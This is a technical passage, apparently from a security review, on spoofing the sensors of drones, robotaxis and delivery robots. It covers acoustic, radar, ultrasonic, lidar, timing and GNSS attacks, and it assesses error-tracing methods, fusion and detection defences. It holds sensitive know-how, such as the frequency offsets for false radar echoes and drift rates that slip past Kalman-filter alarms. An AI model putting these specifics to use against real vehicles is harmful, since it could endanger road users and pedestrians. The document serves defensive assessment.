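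In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used this to make a drone switch from following one person to following another. The attack moves the camera so that the second person appears where the tracking software expects the first. In simulation, it disrupted 93.6% of trials. The drone followed the wrong person in 75.0% and lost its target in 18.6%. Software that also compared the targets' appearance switched to the wrong person more often than software that relied on motion, because it found the second person instead of losing track of everyone. A camera running at 60 frames a second resisted the attack better than one at 30, because the view moved less between frames.

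The study also reports a 95.5% success rate in physical tests, but 100 of the 110 trials used a drone on a bench. In the ten trials in flight, the drone switched targets six times and lost its target twice. For those flights, the researchers had mounted a sound-producing device on the gimbal. An attacker would need access to the drone to mount one, for instance by posing as a maintenance technician, so an operator can reduce the risk by controlling and inspecting servicing work.

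A delivery drone may inspect a landing site with a stabilised camera, and an attacker could use sound to blur the image. Zhang and colleagues' *SoK* describes an attack that combines this blur with a printed pattern. The pattern has no effect until the sound starts, so someone who checks it beforehand would find nothing wrong.

### The limits of distance and aim

The speaker was about 10 centimetres from the sensor in the 2015 and 2017 studies and in Li and colleagues' tests without physical contact. Sound intensity falls with the square of distance, so a speaker 5 metres away would need about 2,500 times the power to have the same effect.

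Son and colleagues calculated that their speaker could bring the drone down from about 17 centimetres. A far louder source, producing 140 decibels at one metre, could in theory do it from about 38 metres, but they did not test this, and the calculation accounts only for the spreading of the sound. The attacker would also have to keep a narrow beam on a moving drone and know which tone affects its sensor. Li and colleagues put the range of earlier demonstrations at 10 centimetres to 7.6 metres, and suggest that long-range emitters or lasers might exceed 100 metres. The laser method uses powerful pulses of light to make the sensor vibrate. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has worked only in the laboratory.

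Radio waves can disturb inertial sensors without moving the sensor's internal mass. As with lidar, they induce small voltages in the circuits that read the sensor. They can also enter through power and signal wires. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) treats both sound and radio interference as current threats to small drones. Like sound attacks, radio attacks need a nearby, well-aimed source. Metal shielding and good grounding weaken them.

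### False radar returns

A typical car radar transmits a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily in repeated sweeps. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further. The radar calculates the distance from the difference Δ*f*:

*d* = *c* × Δ*f* / (2 × *S*)

where *c* is the speed of light and *S* is how fast the frequency rises. If it rises by 15 megahertz every microsecond, a car 50 metres away produces a difference of 5 megahertz. An attacker who sends an imitation sweep that produces a difference of only 3 megahertz creates an object at 30 metres.

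Radar also measures speed, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. This is the Doppler effect, and the shift is

*f*(Doppler) = 2 × *v* / *λ*

where *v* is the speed of approach and *λ* is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 4 millimetres, an approach speed of 10 metres per second raises the frequency by 5 kilohertz. By adding 5 kilohertz to a false echo, an attacker can make a stationary object appear to approach at that speed. *DRO* (2025), a paper on radar navigation, explains that motion also disturbs the distance measurement, and that two measurements of the same object can separate distance from speed. A convincing false echo therefore has to be consistent in both.

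An attacker can also move a real object's apparent position. A tracking radar looks for each target's next echo in a short window around the expected arrival time. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) describes how a false return can pull this window away from the real echo, much as a gradual takeover shifts a satellite position:

apparent distance = true distance + *v* × (*t* − *t*₀)

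where *t*₀ is the time the attack starts and *v* is the speed at which the attacker moves the false return. At 5 metres per second, a car 20 metres ahead appears to be 40 metres away after four seconds. If the attacker changes only the timing, the Doppler measurement will not match the growing distance, so more capable attacks shift both together.

Researchers have built cheap versions of radar spoofing attacks. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) cites one that falsified distance using a copy of a radar chip and a small controller board, and another that falsified distance and speed at once. It also lists manoeuvres that researchers have tried to provoke, including emergency braking and lane changes.

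False echoes weaken with distance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attacker also has to estimate when the next sweep will start, control the angle precisely to falsify direction, and send a continuous series of signals to make an object appear to move.

A reflector avoids the timing problem by returning the radar's own signal. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) cites two 2023 attacks of this kind on car radars, TileMask and mmSpoof. Zhang and colleagues list randomised sweeps as a radar defence but give no measured results. Randomised sweeps should work against an attacker who has to predict the sweep, but a reflected signal has the right pattern even when the sweep is unpredictable.

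### Ultrasound around a slow robot

Ultrasonic sensors matter most to sidewalk robots, which operate close to people, walls and kerbs. The sensor times the echo of a sound pulse, usually at 40 to 50 kilohertz, much as a lidar times its laser pulses. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so an echo from one metre away takes about six milliseconds. *SoundFence* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) explains that existing sensors accept the first echo without checking where it came from. The researchers spoofed all three commercial models they tested.

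The sensor uses the first echo it receives, so a false echo can make an obstacle appear closer than the real object but not farther away. To hide a real object, the attacker also has to suppress its echo, for example with sound-absorbing foam. A blanket about 20 centimetres from the sensor was enough to do this with two of the three models, but the third, a weatherproof sensor, still registered an echo.

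A single false echo sent at a random moment usually succeeds less than 10% of the time, according to earlier work that Lou and colleagues cite. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes attackers who repeat their pulses fast enough that one always arrives in time, though the false distance then tends to fluctuate.

A false obstacle is hard to hold steady when the target is moving. If a robot's sensor measures 20 times a second and the robot drives at 20 mph towards an attacker who sends pulses at a fixed rate, it covers 45 centimetres between measurements, which shifts the false obstacle by about 22 centimetres each time. At 4 mph the shift is only 4 or 5 centimetres, and there is no shift when the robot is waiting at a kerb. Slow robots are therefore easier targets, but the likely result is a blocked delivery or a low-speed bump.

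SoundFence, a defence by Lou and colleagues, randomly varies the interval between pulses. A real echo keeps the same delay after each pulse, but a false echo sent on a fixed schedule does not, which makes the measured distance jump. The method needs no extra hardware, and in tests with commercial sensors it detected more than 95% of abnormal readings with few false alarms. An attacker who can hear each pulse and respond in time would be harder to detect this way, so SoundFence also compares the shape of the received signals.

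### Comparing the physical defences

| Defence | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Foam or a closed casing | Sound travelling through air | Takes up space, traps heat |
| Soft mounting | Vibration travelling through the frame | Does not block sound in the air |
| Metal shielding and grounding | Radio interference | Adds weight |
| Better filter and amplifier | Resonance reaching the data | Adds cost; the sensor's maker has to fit it |
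| Inertial sensors with different resonances | A single tone | An attacker could play several tones |
| Randomised radar sweeps | Imitation signals | Reflected signals still match |
| Randomised ultrasonic timing | False echoes on a fixed schedule | Detects the attack but does not restore the distance |

Shielding a gyroscope from sound reduces interference more on some axes than on others. Son and colleagues tested a paper box, an acrylic panel, an aluminium plate and foam as barriers between a speaker and a gyroscope, and found little difference between the materials. The disturbance fell to 16% and 24% of its original level on two axes, but only to 60% on the third. Protection also varies between casings. Trippel and colleagues found the same accelerometer model in two Samsung phones, but sound produced false readings of 2 g in one and 0.4 g in the other. An operator therefore needs test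 results for the assembled robot, because results for the bare sensor can overstate or understate the robot's vulnerability.

Trippel and colleagues also proposed two changes to how a sensor takes samples. One adds a random delay to each sample, so the vibration no longer looks like a steady acceleration and averaging removes most of it. The other takes two samples half a vibration apart. The false parts are then equal and opposite:

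½ × [(true + *e*) + (true − *e*)] = true

where *e* is the error caused by the sound. Both methods fail if the amplifier has already cut off the peaks. They also need software that controls the exact moment of sampling, which many digital sensors do not allow. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, class shielding, circuit changes and sampling changes alike as hardware modifications, so a fleet that is already in service may not be able to add them.

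Using several inertial sensors is a more practical defence for drones, and Zhang and colleagues report that flight controllers such as Pixhawk already combine sensors with different resonances. This variety matters more than the number of sensors, because one tone could disturb two copies of the same chip at once. In Trippel and colleagues' tests, both samples of every model behaved identically.

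The 2026 drone survey finds that existing defences fail in real flight conditions, where vibration, temperature changes and electrical noise hide the signs of an attack or set off false alarms. A detector's success in bench tests therefore doesn't show that it will work in flight.

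## Working out which false readings can cause physical harm

A false reading causes harm only if the error passes through every later stage of the robot's software and changes how the robot moves. To assess the risk, analysts trace each error from the sensor to the wheels and write down what must be true at each step for the error to reach the next one.

### A procedure for tracing errors

1. List every channel through which the outside world can change the robot's data, including minor ones such as microphones. Note whether the software uses each channel for the robot's own position, for its surroundings or for both.
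2. Trace each possible error through fusion, tracking, prediction and planning until it changes a movement or disappears.
3. Write down the condition that lets the error pass each step, and check it against the actual robot. Mark it as met, not met or unknown.
4. Rate the physical outcome by who could be hurt, how badly, and how easily an attacker could find or create the necessary situation.

If it is unknown whether a condition is met, the assessor should assume it is until someone has tested it. Reliably blocking one condition is enough to close a path to harm, so the assessor can look for the one that is easiest to block.

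Xu and colleagues identified seven general routes from a false reading to a wrong action. In the shortest, false motion data goes straight to the controller, as when sound upsets a drone's balance. Others involve a second sensor, so an assessment that treats each sensor separately would miss them. For example, a car may use its estimated position to decide which part of the camera image should contain its traffic light. A false position can then make the car obey the wrong light, even though the camera recorded every light correctly.

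### The error-propagation graph

In their 2025 survey *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues used 121 papers on attacks and defences to turn this kind of tracing into a graph. Each node is an attack, an error in one component, or a physical outcome such as a collision. An arrow between two nodes has a condition, such as "lidar dominates sensor fusion". The nodes also have properties that determine whether an error can spread further, and three of these matter most.

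| Property | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker does not control the error | The error is targeted but considerably uncertain | The attacker controls the error reliably |
| Continuity | The error lasts one frame | It affects several frames, but not consistently | It appears in every frame |
| Distance to the vehicle | Close enough to trigger an immediate response | Near enough to matter soon | Too far away to affect the vehicle directly |

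An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can reach at most the middle level of continuity. Even at 90%, the chance of six successes in a row is only 0.9⁶, or 53%, if each frame is independent.

Tracking software keeps following an object through short gaps in detection, which makes it easier for an attacker to fake an object and harder to hide a real one. A car's memory for traffic signs has the same effect.

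Two specialists drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. Zhang and colleagues also asked 15 security researchers to check a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 53% approved of how it handled uncertainty. This limits the graph's usefulness to an operator, because it can show that a path exists without showing how likely an attack is to reach the end of it. Most of the researchers thought an expert could draw a graph of a familiar paper in under an hour.

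### A ghost vehicle on two paths

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an attacker injects lidar points that look like a car ahead, hoping to make a robotaxi brake hard.

On the direct path, the lidar detector falsely reports a car immediately in front and the planner brakes. This path usually fails because the false car has to be close, and a real car a few metres away returns a dense cloud of points that is hard to imitate. The researchers consider false objects within five metres difficult to create against modern lidars and robust detectors.

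On the prediction path, the false car stays farther away but moves. Suppose it appears 20 metres ahead in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, travelling 5 metres per second slower than the robotaxi and drifting towards the robotaxi's lane at 1 metre per second. The prediction software calculates that in three seconds it will be 5 metres ahead and half a metre to the side. The planner brakes for that predicted position, although no false point has come closer than 20 metres.

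The prediction path needs an error that lasts through many frames and moves plausibly. Zhang and colleagues think existing lidar spoofing can produce such an error, but this seems to overestimate what spoofing can do to newer lidars with random firing times. An earlier study by Zhang's team found that sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame. On an older lidar with a predictable scan, the prediction path is the more worrying of the two. Both paths work only if sensor fusion gives the lidar more weight than the camera.

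Tracking can turn even a wrong label into a larger error. In a test on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction software to use. The car therefore had no predicted path for a time, although its measured position was correct throughout.

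### Why fusion stops many attacks

If an attacker erases a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still detect the person. How much this helps depends on the rule that combines the sensors. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of deceiving the camera and, independently, a 30% chance of deceiving the lidar. If the robot moves only when both report a clear path, the chance of hiding an obstacle is

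0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

but a false obstacle in either sensor stops the robot, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%

A robot that brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle is less likely to stop for a false obstacle but more likely to miss a real one. With a third sensor and a majority vote, the chance of each error is about 22%. A buyer therefore needs to know which error a fusion system is designed to prevent.

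Many current systems combine sensor readings with a neural network instead of a vote, and the network learns how much weight to give each sensor. Its response to an attack is hard to predict without a test, and only four of the 59 attacks in Zhang and colleagues' catalogue had such a test. It is unknown whether the other 55 would still work after the readings are combined, so an assessor should not assume that they would succeed or that they would fail.

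An April 2026 review by Khan, Islam and Hasan, also titled *SoK*, found the same gap in 48 studies of attacks on perception. Only seven investigated attacks on fusion, and only 15 included real-world tests. Sixteen proposed some form of fusion as a defence, but the reviewers found no evidence that it would stop the attacks in question. They go further than Zhang and colleagues, arguing that fusion creates a new target because an attacker can exploit the method that reconciles the sensors' readings. This might happen in three ways.

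### When one sensor outweighs the others

Sensor fusion gives little protection if the result depends almost entirely on the sensor under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five models that combine a camera with radar. They applied eight kinds of disturbance to the camera images, including blur and lens distortion, and three to the radar points. Moderate camera disturbances severely degraded the results, while the radar disturbances had smaller effects. According to the researchers, this is because the models rely on dense image data and filter sparse radar points.

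The comparison is imperfect because camera and radar disturbances have no common scale of strength, but it suggests that radar could not compensate for a bad image in these models. The study used recorded data and disturbed one sensor at a time.

The dominant sensor varies with the design and the task. In FusionRipper, GNSS dominated when the lidar match was poor. An operator can look for the dominant sensor with little effort by degrading one sensor at a time in recorded data from its own robots. If the output hardly changes when the camera data are wrong, the camera offers little protection against a false lidar reading.

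An attacker can also exploit what one sensor cannot measure well. A single camera shows an object's direction more reliably than its distance. False lidar points in the same direction as a real car can therefore agree with the image while placing the car at the wrong distance. Zhang and colleagues list one such attack, which falsifies only the lidar data.

### When an attacker deceives both sensors together

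In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) designed virtual pedestrian-like objects to evade both a camera detector and a camera-lidar fusion detector. They inserted the objects into recorded driving scenes, turned to four different angles. They report high success rates against both detectors, which suggests that a single shape can deceive both kinds of sensor, at least in simulation.

Nobody has shown that these objects would work if someone built them. Designing them also required repeated confidence scores from both detectors, which a stranger cannot normally get from a commercial robotaxi. The attack hides only the planted object. A vehicle might hit that object or swerve too late, but a nearby pedestrian would remain as visible as before.

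Khan and colleagues simulated the opposite attack, making the detector report a pedestrian who was not there. They pasted a picture of a person into a camera image and added matching lidar points in the same place. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. They conclude that redundant sensors can reinforce an error instead of catching it when the false data match.

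The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The paper calls the detector a fusion model, but the detector was PointPillars, which the paper's background section describes as working on lidar points. The paper reports no run with only one sensor falsified, so it is unclear whether the camera image affected the score.

The physical attack would also be difficult. The attacker would have to align the two false signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. At 10 metres per second, a car moves half a metre in 50 milliseconds. The attacker would also have to know roughly how the camera and lidar are positioned relative to each other, and infrared filters on car cameras would weaken the projected image. The researchers acknowledge these obstacles and claim only that the fusion software would be vulnerable if someone overcame them.

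### When sensor data come from different moments

Fusion software has to combine measurements from the same instant. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues tested what happens when genuine data from one sensor arrive late but carry a current timestamp. The table gives detection scores for cars, out of 100.

| Model | No delay | Camera one frame late | Lidar one frame late | Both one frame late |
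|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |

One late lidar frame cut MVXNet's score by 88.5%. Delaying the camera, even by five frames, made no difference, so the model effectively relied on lidar alone. The camera mattered more in a separate tracking model, where a delay of three camera frames reduced accuracy by 73%.

These scores penalise misplaced boxes as well as missed cars, so they do not mean that nine out of ten cars went undetected. The lidar in the MVXNet test recorded about ten frames a second, so an object moving at 10 metres per second shifts by about a metre between frames. BEVFusion's score stayed almost the same whether the lidar was one frame late or five, although older data should be less accurate. The size of its drop at one frame may therefore partly reflect how the researchers introduced the delay.

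A simulation of the complete Autoware driving system gives stronger evidence of harm. Shahriar and colleagues repeatedly replaced current lidar data with old data. In one run, the simulated car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The old data also disturbed localisation until the car struck a kerb.

The attacker in these tests needs access to the vehicle's internal network, so this is hacking rather than sensor spoofing. The researchers also did not test a physical vehicle. But Zhang and colleagues cite other attacks that slow perception software from outside the vehicle, such as by projecting patterns in the dark, and report delays of more than eight seconds in some cases. Nobody seems to have demonstrated a projected pattern causing a crash in a vehicle that uses sensor fusion.

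Timing attacks are the best support for Khan and colleagues' argument, because they disturb the alignment between sensors, which a robot with only one sensor doesn't have. For most other attacks, fusion adds a condition that the attacker must meet and removes none. The evidence favours keeping fusion and testing it as a possible target. It also favours treating a supplier's claim that "the other sensors would catch it" as unverified until someone has tried the attack.

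### A sidewalk robot at a road crossing

A robot moving at 4 mph takes about 5.6 seconds to cross a road 10 metres wide. A car at 30 mph covers 75 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to detect cars from at least 75 metres away before it sets off, and an error at that distance can be as dangerous as one right in front of it. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, distant errors count as harmless to the vehicle. For a slow robot crossing fast traffic, seconds are a better measure of closeness than metres.

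The table applies the procedure to a robot with cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and GNSS. The priorities are judgements based on how severe the harm would be and how hard the conditions are to meet, because there seems to be no published spoofing test of a sidewalk robot at a crossing.

| Threat | Conditions for harm | Likely harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar or camera misses an approaching car | The other sensor cannot stop the robot from setting off; the error lasts until it does | The car hits the robot or swerves into someone | High |
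| False ultrasonic obstacle in mid-road | The attacker is within a few metres; ultrasound alone can stop the robot | The robot stands in a traffic lane | High |
| False satellite position | GNSS outweighs the match between camera and map | The robot obeys the wrong traffic light or misjudges the kerb | Medium |
| Imitation "walk" signal | The robot does not check for traffic separately | The robot enters the road in front of traffic | Medium |
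| Late camera or radar data | The software does not notice the delay | Cars appear farther away than they are | Medium |
| Sound disturbs the inertial sensors | The source is very close; the software ignores the wheel encoders | The robot veers slightly or stops | Low |

A false ultrasonic obstacle would rank low on a sidewalk, where stopping only delays the robot by a few minutes. At a crossing, the same cheap attack keeps the robot in front of cars for as long as the attack lasts. An operator should therefore set priorities for each combination of sensor and place, including driveways, kerbs and crowded pavements.

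A late reading is harder to rank because the danger depends on traffic. If the data are one second old, a car approaching at 30 mph is about 13 metres closer than it appears. That could cause a collision if the robot is crossing through a small gap in traffic, but it wouldn't matter on an empty road. Delivery robots use the same crossings every day, so an attacker can make a collision more likely by waiting until traffic is heavier.

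Before setting off, the robot could require both camera and radar to report a clear road. This rule blocks the first threat unless the attacker deceives both sensors, but a false car in either one keeps the robot waiting at the kerb. In the middle of the road, a rule that stops the robot whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle would make the second threat worse.

### What an end-to-end test must include

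A claim that an attack causes harm is credible if the test starts with a physical signal at the sensor and ends with a measured movement of the robot. The roadside laser test at 60 km/h used a physical signal, but a human drove the car. Shahriar and colleagues measured the resulting movement only in simulation, without a physical signal or a real vehicle. A "hardware in the loop" test may also lack a robot and a live sensor. In their study, the hardware was three Raspberry Pi computers that exchanged recorded data at one frame a second.

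The test has to use the software that the fleet runs. Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a self-driving system, but a full system may stop an error that this setup lets through. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an attack placed objects around a parked car so that the prediction software expected the car to move. Baidu's Apollo does not predict the path of a stationary object, so the error would not have affected how the vehicle drove.

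The measured outcome should be physical, such as the smallest gap to another road user, the force of braking or the place where the robot stopped. Detection and tracking scores can stay high even in dangerous situations. When Shahriar and colleagues delayed both sensors by the same five frames, the tracking score fell by only 1.4%, even though the tracker was working with a scene half a second old. A car at 30 mph travels almost seven metres in that time.

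Each attack also needs matching runs without the attack, and the report should include the runs that failed. The weather, light, distance and speed should vary across the robot's working range. Much of this testing is too expensive or dangerous to do entirely on a road, but common driving simulators do not model how a laser affects a sensor, according to Khan and colleagues. A practical compromise is to record the sensor's errors on a closed track and feed them into a simulation of many different crossings. A smaller set of full tests with a real robot can check whether the simulation predicts its movements correctly.

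One successful attack is enough to prove that a robot has a weakness, but showing that it is safe takes more evidence, because an attack may fail only because it was poorly designed. Testers should know how the robot combines its sensors and try to defeat that method, including by attacking two sensors at once. They also need many runs, because if none of *n* independent runs ends in harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Thirty runs without harm are compatible with an attack that causes harm one time in ten, and it takes about 300 to lower the limit to 1%. This limit applies only to the attacks and conditions tested.

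## Detecting spoofing by comparing sensors with each other

If a sidewalk robot's GNSS position jumps ten metres to the left but its wheel and inertial sensors register no such movement, at least one of them must be wrong. This comparison can detect even replayed satellite signals, which pass authentication. But sensor readings also differ slightly without an attack, so a designer has to choose how large a difference should trigger an alarm.

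### Prediction, residual and threshold

A Kalman filter, the method Apollo uses for localisation, already calculates most of what this comparison needs. It predicts the robot's position from wheel and inertial data, then subtracts the prediction from the GNSS position to get the residual. In two dimensions, the residual has an east-west part *r*ₓ and a north-south part *r*ᵧ. Each has the variance *S* = *P* + *R*, the sum of the variances of the prediction and the GNSS position. The filter then calculates the score

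*D* = (*r*ₓ² + *r*ᵧ²) / *S*

If *D* is above a threshold, the filter raises an alarm and can reject the GNSS position. Otherwise it moves the estimate towards that position by the fraction *K* = *P* / *S*.

Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation on each axis of 0.5 metres for the prediction and 1.5 metres for GNSS. Then *S* = 0.5² + 1.5² = 2.5 square metres. Without an attack, the chance that *D* exceeds a threshold *τ* is

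*e*^(−*τ*/2)

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, *τ* has to be 9.21. The alarm then sounds when the GNSS position is more than √(9.21 × 2.5) = 4.8 metres from the prediction.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per test is far too high in practice, because ten independent tests a second would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. At a rate of one in a million, *τ* rises to 27.6 and the distance to 8.3 metres, and a false alarm occurs about every 28 hours. That may be acceptable for one robot, but a fleet of 3,000 would still average one false alarm every 33 seconds.

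City streets make these rates worse. Reflected signals cause large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts, and a building that distorts one measurement will usually distort the next, so the formula will probably give too low a false-alarm rate. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a residual test on three phones. A strong spoofing signal reliably pushed the residual over the threshold, but reflections and weak satellite signals also raised it.

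### Why a slow drift gets through

In the example, *K* is 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1, so each accepted GNSS position pulls the estimate a tenth of the way towards it. Suppose an attacker makes the false position drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second, or 5 centimetres per measurement. The residual grows only until each correction is as large as each new step of the drift:

residual = drift per measurement / *K* = 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 metres

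After a minute, the false position is 30 metres from the true one and the filter's estimate is 29.5 metres off, but the residual is half a metre, far below both thresholds. With the 4.8-metre threshold, the share of tests that raise an alarm increases from 1% to about 1.2%, which nobody would notice among the ordinary false alarms. A filter that also uses GNSS to correct its speed estimate would follow the drift even more closely.

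### Cumulative tests and an independent reference

A cumulative test adds up small residuals that keep pointing the same way. The most common version, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total *C* for each direction:

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *z* − *k*)

Here *z* is the latest residual in that direction, divided by its standard deviation, and *k* is an allowance that pulls the total back towards zero in normal operation. The alarm sounds when *C* exceeds a limit *h*. According to *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026), a paper on spoofed satellite time, a steady shift *z* triggers the alarm after roughly

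*h* / (*z* − *k*) measurements

and never does so if *z* is no larger than *k*. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

Another approach is to keep a second position estimate that GNSS never corrects. A robot can do this by dead reckoning, which adds up wheel and inertial measurements from a known starting point. The false signal does not affect this estimate, so the gap between it and the GNSS-based estimate grows for as long as the false signal keeps drifting from the true position.

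The table compares the three methods for the robot in the example, each set to give about one false alarm every 28 hours. The cumulative test uses *k* = 0.16 and *h* = 37 and monitors four directions. The robot moves at 4 mph, and its dead reckoning is assumed to be wrong by 2% of the distance travelled.

| Method | Drift of 0.5 m per second | Drift of 0.25 m per second |
|---|---|---|
| Single residual test | No useful detection | No useful detection |
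| Cumulative test | After about 24 s, with a 12 m error | After about 150 s, with a 38 m error |
| Comparison with dead reckoning | Within about 18 s, with a 9 m error | Within about 51 s, with a 13 m error |

At the slower drift, *z* is just below *k*, so the cumulative test raises an alarm only because random noise eventually pushes the total over the limit. Dead reckoning does better here, but its errors also grow, so in this example it would miss a drift slower than about 0.2 metres per second. The robot also has to reset its dead reckoning from time to time. If it takes the new starting point from GNSS during an attack, it copies the false position into the reference, so matching camera images to a map gives a safer starting point.

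Published tests show similar delays. In *Probabilistic detection of GNSS spoofing using opportunistic information* (2023), Kalman and particle filters took more than 2 to 6 seconds to detect gradual deviations, even at false-positive rates of 5% to 15%. Repeated alarms are also weaker confirmation than they seem. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that the outputs of cumulative tests are correlated in time, so three alarms in a row may have a single cause.

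More precise measurements can shorten the delay. A GNSS receiver can track the phase of a satellite's carrier wave to within millimetres. When a car hits a bump, its antenna rises by a few centimetres, which changes the phase of the real signals. The inertial sensor also measures this movement. An attacker cannot predict the bump, so the false signals lack the phase change.

In *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles*, Clements, Yoder and Humphreys (2022) added up this mismatch over two seconds. They simulated attacks by altering measurements recorded on drives in Austin, Texas. The subtlest attack moved the position by half a metre in ten seconds. On a street with fairly low buildings, the test detected it within one second using an industrial-grade inertial sensor and within two seconds using a consumer-grade one. Of two earlier methods they cite, one took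 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres per second and the other three minutes to detect an attack.

Clements and colleagues set the threshold at the largest mismatch in the recordings without an attack, so the test gave no false alarms on those drives, but it might on other roads. Reflections among tall buildings required a higher threshold, at which the test would have missed the subtlest attack with either sensor. The method also needs a reference receiver at a known location and software that commercial passenger cars did not have in 2022.

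### How many false sensors a robot can tolerate

A residual shows that two sources disagree but not which is false. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) points out that sensor fusion makes the false source harder to identify, because the robot checks each sensor against an estimate built from all of them.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a system can recover its true state anyway. They assume that a known linear model describes exactly how the system moves, that its sensors have no noise, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. The false readings can be of any size. Under these assumptions, the system can recover from attacks on any *q* sensors if, for every pair of different states,

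number of sensors that can tell the two states apart > 2*q*

If only 2*q* sensors can distinguish the robot's true state from a false one, an attacker can falsify *q* of them. Half the readings then match the true state and half match the false one, so comparing them can't show which state is real. The true state can therefore be recovered only if fewer than half of these sensors are falsified.

Suppose three sensors each measure how far a robot has travelled along a street. If they report 10, 10 and 40 metres, the robot can conclude that the third reading is false. But if an attacker controls two sensors and makes both report 40 metres, the robot will choose the wrong position. With five sensors, it can tolerate two false readings, because the other three still give the correct distance.

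The sensors must also be suitably redundant, meaning that enough of them measure the same thing. Consider a robot with GNSS, a camera that matches its view to a map, wheel encoders, an accelerometer and a gyroscope. If its whole path were shifted 30 metres to the east, only GNSS and the camera would give different readings, because the other three measure only movement. The robot would need at least three sensors that register the shift to be sure of recovering from even one false sensor, so it cannot be sure, although it has five sensors in total. Fawzi and colleagues prove that "almost all" linear systems reach the maximum, but their result describes systems with arbitrary numbers in their equations. A real robot can easily be an exception if several of its sensors cannot measure position.

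Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings is computationally very hard in general, but a robot with five sensors has only 32 combinations to check. Noise is a bigger problem, because a small false shift can look like ordinary error. This weakens the theorem's guarantee for a real robot, and slow drift is again the hardest case.

Majority voting among sensors fails most seriously when several sensors share a weakness, and adding more of them can make the robot easier to spoof. Suppose a robot estimates its position with one GNSS receiver, a lidar that matches its scans to a map, and a camera that does the same. A GNSS spoofer falsifies only one of the three estimates, so the majority is still correct. If the operator adds two more GNSS receivers as a precaution, the same transmitter falsifies three of the five estimates, and the robot accepts the false position.

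Two identical gyroscopes that respond to the same tone also count as one sensor. So do a GNSS receiver and a lidar localiser that uses the GNSS position to decide which part of the map to search, because a false position can lead the localiser to the wrong place. An operator should therefore count how many separate attacks would be needed to fool all the sensors, not how many devices there are. Other radio networks can add some independence. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) describes a method that compares positions from several kinds of network and can detect a false one as long as enough distance measurements from one of the networks are genuine. The method's tests included field recordings of real GNSS spoofing.

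### Checking lidar localisation against dead reckoning

ISD-SLAM, the defence that Nagata and colleagues proposed against their own moving-wall attack, applies the same idea to lidar. Shadow checks look for impossible objects in a point cloud, whereas ISD-SLAM looks for impossible movements of the robot. It compares the movement that scan matching reports with the movement that dead reckoning reports, and combines the differences in direction and speed into one score:

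*D* = *w*₁ × direction error + *w*₂ × speed error

When *D* exceeds a threshold, the robot ignores the lidar position and continues by dead reckoning. After the attack, it restarts scan matching and joins the new path to the old one by assuming that it moved at a constant velocity in between. A turn or a stop during the attack could therefore leave an error in its position.

In simulation on two test sequences, 96% of ISD-SLAM's alarms were correct (precision) and it detected 97% of what it should have (recall). It also prevented the sharp growth in position error that the attack otherwise caused. The researchers did not test the defence against a real laser.

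Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test, so a precision of 0.96 does not mean that false alarms would be rare in service. If half of the tested moments were under attack, these figures would imply a false alarm in about 4% of normal moments, or one every two and a half seconds for a lidar that scans ten times a second. Before using ISD-SLAM, an operator would need to know its false-alarm rate over many hours of ordinary driving.

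The weights and the threshold are also hard to tune. Nagata and colleagues chose them through 300 rounds of optimisation on a training course, then kept them fixed for tests on other courses. They acknowledge that good weights are hard to find when the course is unknown in advance. This should matter less for a delivery robot that repeats the same routes, though wheel spin on a slippery surface could be mistaken for an attack.

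### Learned detectors and attackers who adapt

A learned detector trains on normal data and raises an alarm when new data do not fit the patterns it learned. It can pick up relationships that a single residual misses, such as how a car's position, steering and speed usually change together. One such detector is a neural network trained only on normal car paths at one roundabout. Attackers could trigger a false collision warning within 1.7 seconds, but the network detected them about half a second before that on average. GPS-IDS, which combines a model of how a car moves with a learned classifier, detected attacks in less than half the time a typical Kalman-filter method took.

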